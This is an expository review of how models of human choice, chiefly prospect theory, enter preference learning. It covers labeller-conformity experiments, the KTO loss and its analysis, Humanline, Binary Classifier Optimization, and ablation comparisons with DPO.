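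This is strong evidence that people did not simply maximize expected points, but weak evidence for prospect theory. The noisy-rational model can never predict that more than half of people will choose the option with the lower expected reward, so its closest possible prediction was an even split. The risk-aware model has five more parameters, which is more than enough to match a single percentage, and Kwon and colleagues measured its fit on the same choices they had used to estimate it. With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts the wrong tower, since the unstable one has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Expected utility would also explain the caution if each extra point is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of points is their square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0.

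Kwon and colleagues then tested whether better predictions help a real robot arm work with people. After practising, ten people built one tower with the robot using the noisy-rational model and one with it using the risk-aware model. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational model predicted the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also felt the work was more efficient, although their overall preference for the risk-aware robot was not quite statistically significant.

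The improvement came from predicting the right tower, and a robot that expected the more popular tower would have had the same advantage. Kwon and colleagues also gave both robots the points and probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether prospect theory helps a robot learn a better reward.

### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model, rather than look for a model that fits people. They used the delivery game and three kinds of intervention. The first showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, either in the same game or in a new one about a spaceship. The third changed only the question, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?"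 to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target model without noise.

| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, after | Regret, control | Regret, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
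| Training, new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

All four control groups agreed with the regret model more often than with the partial return model, which supports the result of the 2022 study. In the last three experiments, most clips came from random moves, so regret's advantage does not depend on choosing pairs where the models disagree.

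Showing people the quantity worked for both models, but it requires the true reward, which a real labelling project would not have. Training and rewording are practical, and both moved people towards partial return. They had less effect on agreement with regret, which was already higher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring, and people in that group reported more difficulty concentrating.

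In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to draw attention to decisions lowered agreement with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another question, meant to make people consider actual outcomes and future prospects, instead made their answers significantly more likely under the regret model. Designers therefore cannot assume that people will interpret a question as intended.

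Outside the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual answers, so they probably understate how much the results depend on who took part. In the experiment with training in the same game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

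The learned rewards usually improved as well. Displaying either quantity, or changing the question in the ordinary game, produced near-optimal policies more often at almost every training set size. Training people to use partial return in the same game made their answers fit the model much better, but the learned rewards performed poorly because the data contained too few clips that ended early, which again made the reward per move hard to identify. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons with early endings helped considerably. In the spaceship game, training people to use regret improved the policies without making their answers fit the regret model any better, so a better fit cannot explain that improvement.

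These interventions may change the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. However, people trained to use partial return rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained to use regret in the same game. Some answers in the partial-return group therefore came from people following a rule they did not fully accept.

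This does little harm if the program is given the rule and the person applies it to their own values. Someone can accurately report which clip has the higher partial return without thinking that clip is better. In ordinary labelling, though, people do not have a list of rewards to add up. A labeller told to judge only immediate outcomes might ignore a risk they care about, and the program could not recover that concern from the answers.

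A vague question doesn't avoid the problem, because labellers then decide for themselves what "prefer" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats human feedback as a survey measurement, where wording always affects the answer. They suggest collecting answers under several models, since partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Doing so also partly tests the objection, because if two interventions change only how people answer, the rewards learned from both sets of answers should lead to similar behaviour.

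### When the experimenter assigns the reward

The delivery studies could check learned rewards against the true reward because the experimenters had chosen it. But the dollars in the game were imaginary. In the 2022 study, everyone received $5 whatever they chose, so people had no financial reason to adopt the reward they had been taught. Excluding participants who preferred hitting a sheep made the remaining group more likely to share the assigned reward, but it also excluded anyone who understood the game and had other preferences.

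A test of fit therefore tests both the choice model and the assumption that people adopted the assigned reward. Suppose someone compares clips A and B by adding up rewards, but also enjoys seeing the van make progress and values the progress in clip A at $4. To this person, A is worth $2 more than B, so they choose it 88% of the time. The regret model makes the same prediction for someone who cares only about the assigned dollars. To tell these people apart, an experimenter would need other evidence about what they value, such as choices in which progress and good decisions conflict.

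When people accept a game's reward as their goal, researchers can use how well a model fits their choices to rule out models and to learn which features of a clip people notice. The human data from Hong and colleagues are also limited to this kind of setting, since the players' goal was to land a spacecraft on a given pad. People who judge essays or medical advice apply their own values, and nobody has a true reward to compare with the learned one. Researchers can still check whether a model predicts new choices, and whether a reward learned from one kind of question predicts the answers to another.

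## How prospect theory becomes a training loss

Developers can also build a theory of human choice into a training loss without first fitting it to anyone's choices. The best-known example is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) modified prospect theory's value function so that a neural network could train on it, and used it to train language models on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

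Such labels are easier to collect than comparisons, since a user can give a thumbs-up without reading a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues converted existing preference data by splitting each pair and labelling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. They call this naive, because the better of two bad answers then counts as desirable.

### From a label to a loss

KTO starts from the implied reward r, which is the log-ratio in the DPO loss without the penalty weight κ. If r is 5, the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the response.

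KTO's reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of responses sampled from the policy, which equals the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Sampling new responses at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. For example, log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0 give an estimate of 1. The correctly matched pairs would give a poor estimate, because people often picked those responses for being especially good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, towards whatever responses the person had judged recently.

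The next step turns the gap between r and z₀ into a number between 0 and 1:

s = σ(β_KTO · (r − z₀))

The saturation parameter β_KTO, usually 0.1, sets how quickly this curve flattens. The value of a desirable response is λ_D · s, and the value of an undesirable one is λ_U · (1 − s), where λ_D and λ_U are weights that the developer chooses. The loss is the weight minus the value, averaged over the data:

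loss = λ_D · (1 − s) for a desirable response

loss = λ_U · s for an undesirable response

If both weights are 1, β_KTO is 0.1, the implied reward is 5 and the reference point is 1, then s = σ(0.1 × (5 − 1)) = σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The loss is 0.40 if the response is desirable and 0.60 if it is undesirable. Training raises the probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one.

The strength of that push is β_KTO · s · (1 − s) times the weight, so it shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1. The table compares it with the push from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is −log s for a desirable response.

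| Gap r − z₀ for a desirable response | Push, KTO | Push, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.0002 | 0.0998 |
| −20 | 0.0105 | 0.0881 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0119 |
| 60 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Both losses have a gradient near zero for a desirable response that the policy already strongly favours. For a desirable response that the policy has made very unlikely, cross-entropy has its largest gradient, while KTO's is again near zero. The policy can make a long text this unlikely because log-ratios add up over tokens (word fragments). If the probability of each of 300 tokens falls by 18%, the implied reward falls to about −60.

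Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the KTO update approaches zero as a response's implied reward goes to positive or negative infinity, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. They consider this useful because a response labeled desirable but given a very low implied reward may be mislabeled. However, it may also be a correct example that is hard to learn, in which case KTO underfits. To reduce the underfitting, they suggest a lower β_KTO and more passes through the data.

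The reference point z₀ affects only how strongly each example counts, not the direction of the push, because the program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes gradients. In the example above, raising z₀ from 1 to 5 changes the push from 0.0240 to 0.0250. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe z₀ as a check on crude learning, because if the policy raises a desirable response's probability only by drifting from the reference model in general, z₀ rises too and the value does not improve. But with z₀ held constant, the gradient does not directly push the policy to keep z₀ low.

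### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class that they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the class if it has the form

loss = average of a · v(r − reference point) + constant

Here r is the log-ratio, possibly multiplied by a fixed factor, and the reference point is the average of r over some distribution of responses. The value function v can be any function that never decreases. The factor a can be any nonzero number, and it may differ between examples.

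DPO fits this form if the reference point is the rejected response's implied reward, v is log σ, and a is −1. PPO-Clip, the standard version of PPO, also fits. Its value function is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, with a cap or a floor, and the proof uses a constructed mixture of the two models under which the reference point is 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that these methods work partly because they reflect human biases. Belonging to the class is weak evidence for this, because the definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so even a straight line qualifies as a value function. DPO's log σ is concave for both gains and losses, which implies risk aversion over losses, where prospect theory usually predicts risk-seeking. Because a can have either sign, DPO with every preference reversed also counts as human-aware, although it would train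 a model to give the answers that people rejected.

The definition excludes losses that still vary when the policy and the reference model are the same. This rules out the earlier methods conditional fine-tuning, which trains a model on responses tagged as good or bad, and SLiC, which combines a required margin between two responses with ordinary language modelling. Both fail because they do not measure responses purely against a reference model, a reason that has little to do with psychology.

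In a comparison on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, DPO and a simplified PPO that learned from a fixed dataset did at least as well at every size as the two methods that don't count as human-aware. The difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of being human-aware, because it has only two methods on each side and they differ in many other ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that no human-aware loss is best in every setting.

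### What changed from the psychology

KTO keeps a reference point and a curve that is steepest there, but little else from the 1992 theory.

| | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A sum of money | The log-ratio of two models' probabilities |
| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | Average log-ratio of mismatched responses |
| Value curve | Power function with exponent 0.88 | Logistic function |
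| Loss aversion | λ multiplies outcomes below the reference point | λ_U multiplies responses labelled undesirable |
| Usual setting | λ = 2.25 | λ_D = λ_U = 1 |
| Probability weighting | Included | Left out |
| Source of the parameters | People's choices between gambles | Performance of the trained models |

Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the power function because it made training numerically unstable. The logistic function they used instead also flattens as gains or losses grow, but far faster. In the 1992 model, a second gain of $100 adds 84% as much value as the first. In KTO with β_KTO = 0.1, raising the gap from 100 to 200 adds less than 0.01% of the value that the first 100 added.

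The change to loss aversion matters more. KTO gives a desirable response the weight λ_D whether its implied reward is above or below z₀, whereas prospect theory applies λ only to outcomes below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, at the end of training, every desirable response should be above the reference point and every undesirable one below it, but they concede that the two schemes differ until then.

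The default weights also treat gains and losses equally, and the recommended adjustment corrects for unequal numbers of labels. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Desirable responses then have at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable ones more. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight may work better.

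The "outcome" in KTO is also something nobody experiences. A person who receives a helpful answer is equally well off whether training doubled that answer's probability or multiplied it by 148. The value in the loss therefore describes how far training has moved the model, and only the label reflects what the person thought. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles, and leave the right value function for future work. Comparisons of finished texts would not have helped them choose one, since such data cannot determine the function's shape.

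*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same value function, reference point and weights to train models that write programs.

### What the loss recovers

Suppose people like a particular response with probability p, so that a share p of its labels are desirable. Suppose also that training can set its log-ratio freely, without affecting other responses or the reference point. The expected value is

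p · λ_D · s + (1 − p) · λ_U · (1 − s) = (1 − p) · λ_U + s · [p · λ_D − (1 − p) · λ_U]

This is a straight line in s, so the best s is at one end of its range. If the bracket is positive, training should push the log-ratio up without limit, and if it is negative, down without limit. The bracket changes sign at

p = λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights the threshold is 0.5. If undesirable responses count 2.25 times as much, it rises to 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69. The best solution therefore only separates responses above the threshold from those below it, and treats a response that 70% of people like the same as one that 99% like.

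With cross-entropy, the expected loss is −p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = p. The best gap between r and z₀ is then log[p / (1 − p)] / β_KTO, so it rises steadily with p. The table gives the best gap for β_KTO = 0.1.

| Share who like the response | KTO, equal weights | KTO, losses count 2.25 times | Cross-entropy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | As low as possible | As low as possible | −2.0 |
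| 55% | As high as possible | As low as possible | 2.0 |
| 65% | As high as possible | As low as possible | 6.2 |
| 75% | As high as possible | As high as possible | 11.0 |
| 95% | As high as possible | As high as possible | 29.4 |

Under cross-entropy, weighting undesirable labels 2.25 times as much would lower every number in the last column by 8.1 without changing the differences between them. In KTO, the same weight changes which responses the model learns to produce.

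Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, connect the cross-entropy version to DPO. They prove that for a preferred response with implied reward r_w and a rejected one with r_l, measured on DPO's scale,

−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is cross-entropy on two separate labels, so lowering the right side limits how large the DPO loss can be. The two losses need not have the same minimum, but the bound gives a reason, independent of prospect theory, to train on separate labels. Jung and colleagues also subtract from both rewards the midpoint between the average rewards of liked and disliked responses. This shift brings the two sides closer together and works much like KTO's reference point.

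Real training does not reach KTO's two-group solution. With equal weights, the average push on a response is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who like it. From the same starting gap, a response that 99% of people like therefore initially rises 49 times as fast as one that 51% like, and a run that stops early preserves some of this difference. Most responses also have only one label in the data, so the network has to infer p from similar texts. If it cannot treat similar texts differently, the threshold may become even less sharp.

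For long texts, it is fairly reasonable to assume that the log-ratios of different responses can vary independently. If a response has a probability of e^(−300) under the reference model, raising its implied reward to 60 raises its probability to only e^(−240), so the other responses lose almost no probability. The log-ratios are constrained more by the fact that the same network produces all of them.

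*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives this threshold for ordinary classification, where the logistic loss without a logarithm is called the sigmoid loss. This loss has the advantage of tolerating wrong labels. If 20% of labels flip at random, a response that 60% of people like appears to have 56% approval, which is still above one half. With equal weights, random flips at any rate below 50% leave every response on the correct side of the threshold.

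Loss aversion removes this protection. With the threshold at 69%, a response that 75% of people like belongs in the upper group, but flipping 20% of the labels lowers its apparent approval to 65% and puts it in the lower group.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies losses with this resistance on pairs of responses. It proves that minimizing such a loss ranks the responses correctly, provided every pair can occur in the data, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve on the reference model. The threshold determines which response in a pair is better, and enough pairs give a complete ranking. KTO applies the same kind of loss to single responses, where the threshold determines only whether a response is good enough, so two responses on the same side of it remain unranked.

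### Does KTO share the RLHF optimum?

A theorem in *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) conflicts with this derivation. It states that KTO with λ_D = λ_U = 1 and equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

The proof replaces each value v with log[v / (1 − v)] before taking the average. KTO averages v itself, so the policy with the highest average can be different. Suppose two examples have values of 0.80 and 0.80 under one policy, and 0.999 and 0.55 under another. The first policy has the higher average value, 0.80 against 0.77. After the replacement, the second has the higher average, 3.55 against 1.39.

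The replaced objective does not lead to the RLHF policy either. It is proportional to the average implied reward of desirable responses minus that of undesirable ones. A policy can raise this difference without limit by making one undesirable response less and less likely, so the objective has no best policy. RLHF has one because of its divergence penalty.

RLHF and KTO can favor very different policies, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, the reference model writes each equally often, and 80% of people like A, 60% like B and 10% like C. If each response appears equally often in the data, half the labels are desirable, as the theorem requires. If the true reward is the log-odds of being liked, which is what cross-entropy would recover, the best policy under RLHF with κ = 0.1 writes A more than 99.9% of the time. The best policy under KTO with β_KTO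 = 0.1 writes A about 75% of the time, B about 25% and C never.

A and B cannot both rise without limit here, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. They share the probability roughly in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. A larger κ brings RLHF closer to this split, but C's probability stays above zero for any finite reward and positive κ.

### Two theorems about KTO and DPO

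Ethayarajh and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why KTO might outperform DPO on the same data. Both depend on assumptions that limit what they explain.

The first is that preferences do not determine how much people value each response. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences and the best policy unchanged, but changes the values if the reference point stays fixed. With β_KTO = 1, a reference point of 0 and rewards of 1 and 0, the values are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95, although people still choose the first response 73% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a method can fit preferences perfectly without maximizing human value.

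The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. In KTO, however, the reference point is meant to be an average reward. If every reward rises by 3, so does the average, and the values stay the same. The theorem is correct for a person with a fixed standard, but it does not show that KTO recovers that standard from labels.

The other theorem concerns contradictory labels. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and a majority p of people prefer A while the rest prefer B. The best policy under DPO satisfies

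π(A) / π(B) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/κ) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

If 60% prefer A and κ is 0.1, the first factor is about 58. So if the reference model writes B 100 times as often as A, the DPO policy still writes B 63% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update, by contrast, always raises the probability of A relative to B if λ_D = λ_U and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

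The contrast is partly one of wording, because the DPO result describes where training ends and the KTO result describes the direction in which it moves. DPO also raises A's probability in this example, from 1% to 37%. It stops there because the divergence penalty limits how far a 60% majority can move the policy. With only two responses, KTO keeps moving towards A, the majority's choice, until A has all the probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues list this as an ethical concern because it ignores the minority.

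The guarantee also holds only without loss aversion. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2.25 (the 1992 estimate of loss aversion), 60% approval is below the threshold of 0.69, so the labels push down both A and B. The push on B is about three times as strong, but a response that already has nearly all the probability is hard to move. When the reference model writes B 100 times as often as A, the first update lowers A relative to B, so KTO would move away from the majority's choice.

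### Humanline and probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of responses a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) restores probability weighting and uses it to explain why online training, in which the model keeps writing new responses and receiving scores for them, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset.

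Liu and colleagues treat each response's log-ratio as an outcome, as KTO does. A person has an impression of how likely each outcome is, and overweights the extreme ones. They prove that if the training data follow a distribution close to that impression, the average value in the data is close to the value the person perceives. Responses from the current policy follow its actual probabilities, so they differ from the person's impression only by the human distortion. Responses from a better or worse model can differ more. This comparison assumes that people distort the probabilities of texts as they distort those of sums of money, but the study does not measure whether they do.

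Liu and colleagues argue that the distortion is already present in PPO and in GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Both divide each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If this ratio leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, a clipping rule stops the clipped part of the loss from pushing the ratio further out.

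To connect clipping with prospect theory, Liu and colleagues start from the theory's 1992 weighting function, w(p). A long response has a tiny probability p, so w(p) is approximately p^g, where g is the function's curvature parameter. This power splits into a product over tokens, so a program can imitate the weighting by accepting or rejecting one token at a time. The program compares each token's probability ratio with a random cutoff between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters g and 1. Liu and colleagues then allow both a lower and an upper cutoff, with freely chosen parameters. As the spread of the cutoffs shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a fixed range, as in PPO and GRPO clipping.

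The theorem shows that clipping belongs to a family built by generalizing the human weighting rule, but it does not show that clipping distorts probabilities as people do, for two reasons. First, the formula p^g requires that outcomes more extreme than the one in question have almost no probability, which may be true of the best and worst responses but not of typical ones. Second, the Beta parameters must grow without limit to reach a fixed range, while g lies between 0 and 1 for most people.

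In practice, the method makes two changes to an existing algorithm such as DPO, KTO or GRPO:

- Every k steps, the program copies the policy's weights into the reference model just before it updates the policy, so the reference model stays slightly behind.
- Before computing the loss, it clips every token's log-ratio to a range, usually −1.5 to 1.5, which allows a probability to change by a factor of up to about 4.5 in either direction.

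If a token's probability rises from 1% to 10%, its log-ratio is 2.3. The program caps this at 1.5, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each algorithm and measured the resulting model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against a fixed GPT-4 Turbo baseline, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The offline and online data used the same prompts and reward model, but other models wrote the offline responses. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length.

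| Algorithm | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

On this measure, the two changes close the gap between offline and online training for all three algorithms. Without the length adjustment, they close it only partly. Humanline raised offline KTO only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%. It raised offline DPO from 16.1% to 20.2%, compared with 23.0% online, and offline GRPO from 12.6% to 18.1%, compared with 18.8% online.

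The quality of the fixed dataset also matters. With DPO on the larger Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 56.6% to 67.5% when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had written the responses. Online training reached 66.5%. When Llama-3-8B had written the responses, the win rate rose only from 48.6% to 56.3%. Liu and colleagues found that a dataset works worse if its responses are very improbable under the reference model before training begins.

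Most of the improvement comes from updating the reference model. Without the updates, performance was about as bad as in ordinary offline training, although clipping was also needed to close the gap completely. Liu and colleagues justify the updates with an idea about reference points, that people's standards shift as a model improves. They derive clipping from probability weighting, but its exact range made little difference. Five settings gave win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. The results therefore support the training method much more than they support the weighting function.

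The mathematics experiment raises the same doubt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. Sampling new solutions every 64 steps instead of every step made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but the humanline version still reached 59.3% accuracy on MATH500, the same as full online training. It matched online training only when they updated the reference model every 12 to 24 steps. Updating it at every step, which worked best for general instructions, made training collapse. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler possibility is that keeping the reference model close to the model being trained and limiting large changes makes old data safer to learn from, whether a person or a program judges the answers.

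In practice, offline GRPO with humanline is much faster than online GRPO. It took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than twelve times as long. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports Ethayarajh as saying that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, was trained online with humanline, using responses from a slightly older version of the model.

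Liu and colleagues describe the match with online training as an empirical regularity, not a formal guarantee. They also acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to generated text. Testing this directly would require measuring how likely people think a model's responses are, which they consider intractable because a model can write so many.

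## Training comparisons of KTO with simpler losses

KTO might train better models than DPO whether or not prospect theory describes how people judge text. It learns from labels on individual responses instead of pairs, and it largely ignores desirable responses to which the policy gives very low probability. Either feature could help for reasons unrelated to psychology. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the loss at a time, or by comparing KTO with a plain classifier trained on the same labels.

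### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on four Pythia models and three Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against good answers from the preference data. In runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them, and the two losses did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone tended to give long, rambling answers and invent whole conversations, so KTO's advantage there came partly from its stability. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that KTO beat DPO by a larger margin when humans judged the answers than when GPT-4 did.

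The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. A model derived from Mistral-7B initially scored 39.0%. After one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset, it scored 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO.

Because the labels came from split pairs, KTO might have benefited from training on both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, which halved the data, the GSM8K score fell only to 50.0%. They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, where keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. The resulting model won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60% for DPO and 65% for KTO on all the data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so this test shows that KTO can learn from unpaired data, but it doesn't establish that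 KTO trained this way beats DPO.

KTO also worked with very unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised the weight λ_D on the rest to 13.33 to compensate. Llama-7B trained this way still did better than Llama-7B trained with DPO on the full dataset.

### Which parts of the loss matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues then changed parts of KTO and repeated the UltraFeedback training. The table gives scores in percent on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

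| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a concave value function (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable responses count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable responses count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

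Removing the reference point lowered the score on each benchmark by about 4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a 4-point difference is about two standard errors, without counting the randomness of training. The reference point probably helps, but it accounts for less than a third of KTO's lead over DPO on GSM8K.

Making the value function concave lowered KTO's score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, removing nearly all of its advantage over DPO. The changed loss function is binary cross-entropy with KTO's reference point, so its gradient stays large for responses on the wrong side of that point. The flattening of KTO's curve for losses was therefore its most valuable feature in this experiment. Prospect theory includes diminishing sensitivity to losses, but the same curve was already known in ordinary classification for resisting wrong labels, which could explain the benefit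 equally well.

The straight-line version fails because its slope is constant, so training can lower the loss forever by making undesirable responses ever less likely. The collapse on BBH shows that the loss needs to level off somewhere, but not that it should level off in the way human judgements of money do. DPO's loss also levels off for pairs in the right order.

Varying the weights tests loss aversion most directly. Counting undesirable responses twice as much as desirable ones is close to the average human λ of 1.955, yet it lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 47.0% and the BBH score from 52.6% to 30.5%. Favouring desirable responses by the same factor also did harm. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, both changes raised the score slightly, from 30.9% to about 32%, a difference of only two problems.

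One likely reason for the drop is that doubling the weight of undesirable responses raises KTO's approval threshold from 50% to 67%. Training then makes a kind of response less likely even if it wins 60% of its comparisons. This is a problem with the loss. It is little evidence about people, because UltraFeedback's labels are synthetic and both benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not how people feel about them.

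### A plain classifier with a baseline

In the same study, Ethayarajh and colleagues had already run their simplified version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. These binary labels were enough to match DPO on six of the seven models without KTO's value function, and the method fell behind only on the largest.

Jung and colleagues took this further with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which treats the implied reward as a classifier's score and trains the policy with binary cross-entropy. Their proof that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss takes a few lines of algebra. For a preferred response with implied reward r_w and a rejected one with r_l, on DPO's scale,

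DPO loss = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

cross-entropy = log[(1 + e^(−r_w)) · (1 + e^(r_l))] = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l))

The last two terms are always positive, so the cross-entropy is larger.

The two losses can differ widely. If r_w is 4 and r_l is 2, the DPO loss is 0.13, because the preferred response leads by 2 points. The cross-entropy is 2.15, because the classifier is trained to give rejected responses negative scores and this one is positive. Training on cross-entropy would then mostly lower the rejected response's score, although the pair is already in the right order.

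BCO's reward shift deals with this by subtracting a baseline from both rewards. The best baseline for this pair is the midpoint, 3, which turns the rewards into 1 and −1. The cross-entropy falls to 0.63 and the DPO loss stays at 0.13. Unpaired data have no pairs to take midpoints of, so Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the two groups' average rewards. The justification for this baseline is algebraic and involves no claim about human standards.

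They tested the shift on two models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, using UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the Anthropic data, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning by about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy also did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved cross-entropy for both models on both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two of the four combinations.

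These results conflict with the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which cross-entropy with a reference point was far worse than KTO. The two studies used different baselines and different tasks, as one scored reasoning benchmarks and the other judged chat answers. The learning rate may also matter. Jung and colleagues trained every loss at one fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO. A baseline helped in both studies, but KTO's S-shaped curve helped in only one.

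BCO's other component corrects for differences between the prompts behind liked and disliked responses, which no value function can do. Suppose a chatbot writes well but programs badly. Most of its thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels from programming prompts, so a classifier trained on these labels can learn to recognize the topic instead of the quality of the answer. BCO therefore uses a small separate classifier to estimate the odds that a disliked response's prompt came from the liked set, and weights the response by those odds. An 80% chance gives a weight of 4, and a 20% chance gives 0.25.

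To test this, Jung and colleagues took preferred answers mostly from one kind of prompt and rejected answers mostly from another. When only a quarter of the data had both answers to the same prompt, KTO and the unweighted classifier did worse than the fine-tuned starting model on the second kind of prompt, while BCO did better. In a more realistic test, an answer counted as liked only if it had the top helpfulness score. StableLM trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5's answers. Adding only the shift raised this to 13.8%, adding only the weighting raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three datasets built this way.

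### Later comparisons

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with many losses in a single code base. The preference pairs came from self-play on GSM8K's training problems, so they reflect mathematical correctness rather than human taste. In one experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and with each of 19 variants, using five random seeds per loss. No variant was significantly better than DPO. KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K and DPO 49.8%.

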